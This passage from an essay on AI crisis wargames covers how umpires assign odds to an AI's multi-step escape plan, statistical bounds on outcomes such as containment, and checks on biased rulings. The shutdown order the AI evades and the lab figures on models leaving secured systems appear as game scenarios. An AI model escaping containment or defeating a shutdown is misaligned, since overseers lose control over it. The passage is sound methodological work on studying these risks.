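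Multiplying the five 70 per cent chances together gives 17 per cent, but this assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful when all five depend on the same unknown AI. Suppose the umpire thinks the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 45 per cent, so the average chance of success at the first step is still 70 per cent. A strong AI completes all five steps 77 per cent of the time and a weak one 2 per cent. The chance of completing the whole path is the average of the two, about 40 per cent.

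An umpire who thinks this way should raise the odds as the AI succeeds, because each success is evidence that it is strong. After two successes, the chance of a third is about 86 per cent. Rolling at 70 per cent every time would make a strong AI fail too often and a weak one succeed too often. Alternatively, the organisers can roll once for the AI's abilities before play and use the result throughout, much as the AI Futures Project rolls for its AI's values.

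### Outcomes that never came up

Repeating a game helps, but a few runs give little information about rare outcomes. Suppose none of *n* independent runs ends with the AI contained. If the true rate of containment is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

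| Runs without the outcome | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |

RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift and the study of Intelligence Rising are based on these numbers of runs. An outcome that would happen in half of all runs could be missing from a set of four. An organiser would need about 300 runs without the outcome to bring the upper bound on its probability down to 1 per cent. The same calculation applies to something that happens every time. If all four groups in an exercise ask for the same capability, the true share of groups that would ask for it could still be as low as 47 per cent.

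Even these bounds are too optimistic if the runs share umpires, as the Intelligence Rising games did. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but an umpire who thinks containment is impossible will rule it out in every game. Suppose three umpires split 43 games evenly, and the result depends entirely on who is umpiring. The games then provide only three independent observations, and the upper bound is 63 per cent instead of 7. With a single umpire it would be 95 per cent.

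Real games fall somewhere between these extremes, because players and dice also affect the result. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered answers. If the results of two games with the same umpire have a correlation of just 0.1, the correction treats the 43 games as about 18 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 15 per cent. Organisers could estimate the correlation by comparing results across umpires, but three umpires are too few for a good estimate.

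More runs with the same umpires wouldn't remove a bias that they all share. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. All of these bounds describe how often something happens in the game, and they apply to the real world only if the rulings are right. If the organisers have written an event into or out of the script, more runs provide no evidence of how likely it is.

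### Checking the rulings

Organisers can find out how much a ruling on an unprecedented event depends on the person who made it, even though they can't check the ruling against the facts. The most direct way is to have two umpires rule independently on the same action with the same information. If one gives the AI a 20 per cent chance of escape and the other gives it 80, anyone who reads the results knows that this part of the story is unsettled.

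Umpires will sometimes disagree only because each one rules inconsistently, which could account for most of the disagreement between Epstein's two AI umpires under free adjudication. Human umpires should therefore rule on some of the actions a second time, ideally after they have forgotten their first answers.

Agreement between the umpires is less informative. Two umpires who agree on 20 out of 20 rulings could still disagree on as many as 14 per cent in the long run, by the formula above. If both are former regulators, they may also make the same mistake. An organiser learns more by choosing umpires who expect different things from AI.

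Blind rulings take too long to collect during a game in which the umpire has two minutes per plan. But organisers can collect them afterwards, and only for the rulings that a finding depends on. One finding in Epstein's exercise rested on 15 rulings, which a second umpire could probably redo blind in an afternoon. Epstein has proposed a blind human check of 40 rulings from the exercise but hasn't carried it out.

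Another check is to replay a turn with different odds. The umpire gave the shutdown order that the players argued over at the start a 65 per cent chance of success, which set the target at 8, and the roll of 6 failed. The same roll would also have failed at 70 per cent, but it would have succeeded at 75 per cent, where the target is 6. The result therefore depended on a difference of 10 percentage points that nobody in the room could have defended with evidence.

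The organisers can then play the next turn from both results. If officials ask China for help whether or not the shutdown worked, that finding doesn't depend on the ruling. If they ask only after a failure, the organisers should report that the finding does depend on it. A new group is better for the second version, because players who have seen one result know what they are being compared with. The idea dates back to the social scientists' game at RAND, but a two-hour exercise is too short for it.

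Recording reasons takes less effort. Epstein draws on wargaming handbooks in which umpires are asked to note the main assumptions behind each ruling and how confident they are in it. If an umpire writes "The AI escapes because the site was still connected when the order arrived; about 60 per cent, mostly a guess" rather than just "The AI escapes", a critic can check the reason against the earlier turns and a network engineer can challenge it. By Downes-Martin's own argument, though, the stated reason may not be what moved the umpire. Others can still use the record to test whether the ruling is defensible.

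Players' complaints are a weaker check. They can catch a forgotten fact, but Mouat warns organisers about players who think a game is good because they won or bad because they lost. Startin's team explains its assumptions and source documents to the players, which at least gives them something more specific to object to.

Publishing the rules before play lets outsiders object before anyone has a result to defend, but players may then try to exploit the rules. To avoid this, organisers can publish the rules afterwards, together with the orders and dice rolls, so that critics can try different numbers and see which findings change.

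Epstein would also separate questions that can be settled mechanically, such as whether a team kept a promise or had enough money, from those that need judgement, and state how much of the result depends on each. An AI crisis game would benefit from a third group for abilities that somebody has measured. If a laboratory has tested how often a model gets out of a secured system, the designer can put that figure in the table and cite the test. The umpire would still have to guess how far the model's successor would get, but critics would know which number to dispute.
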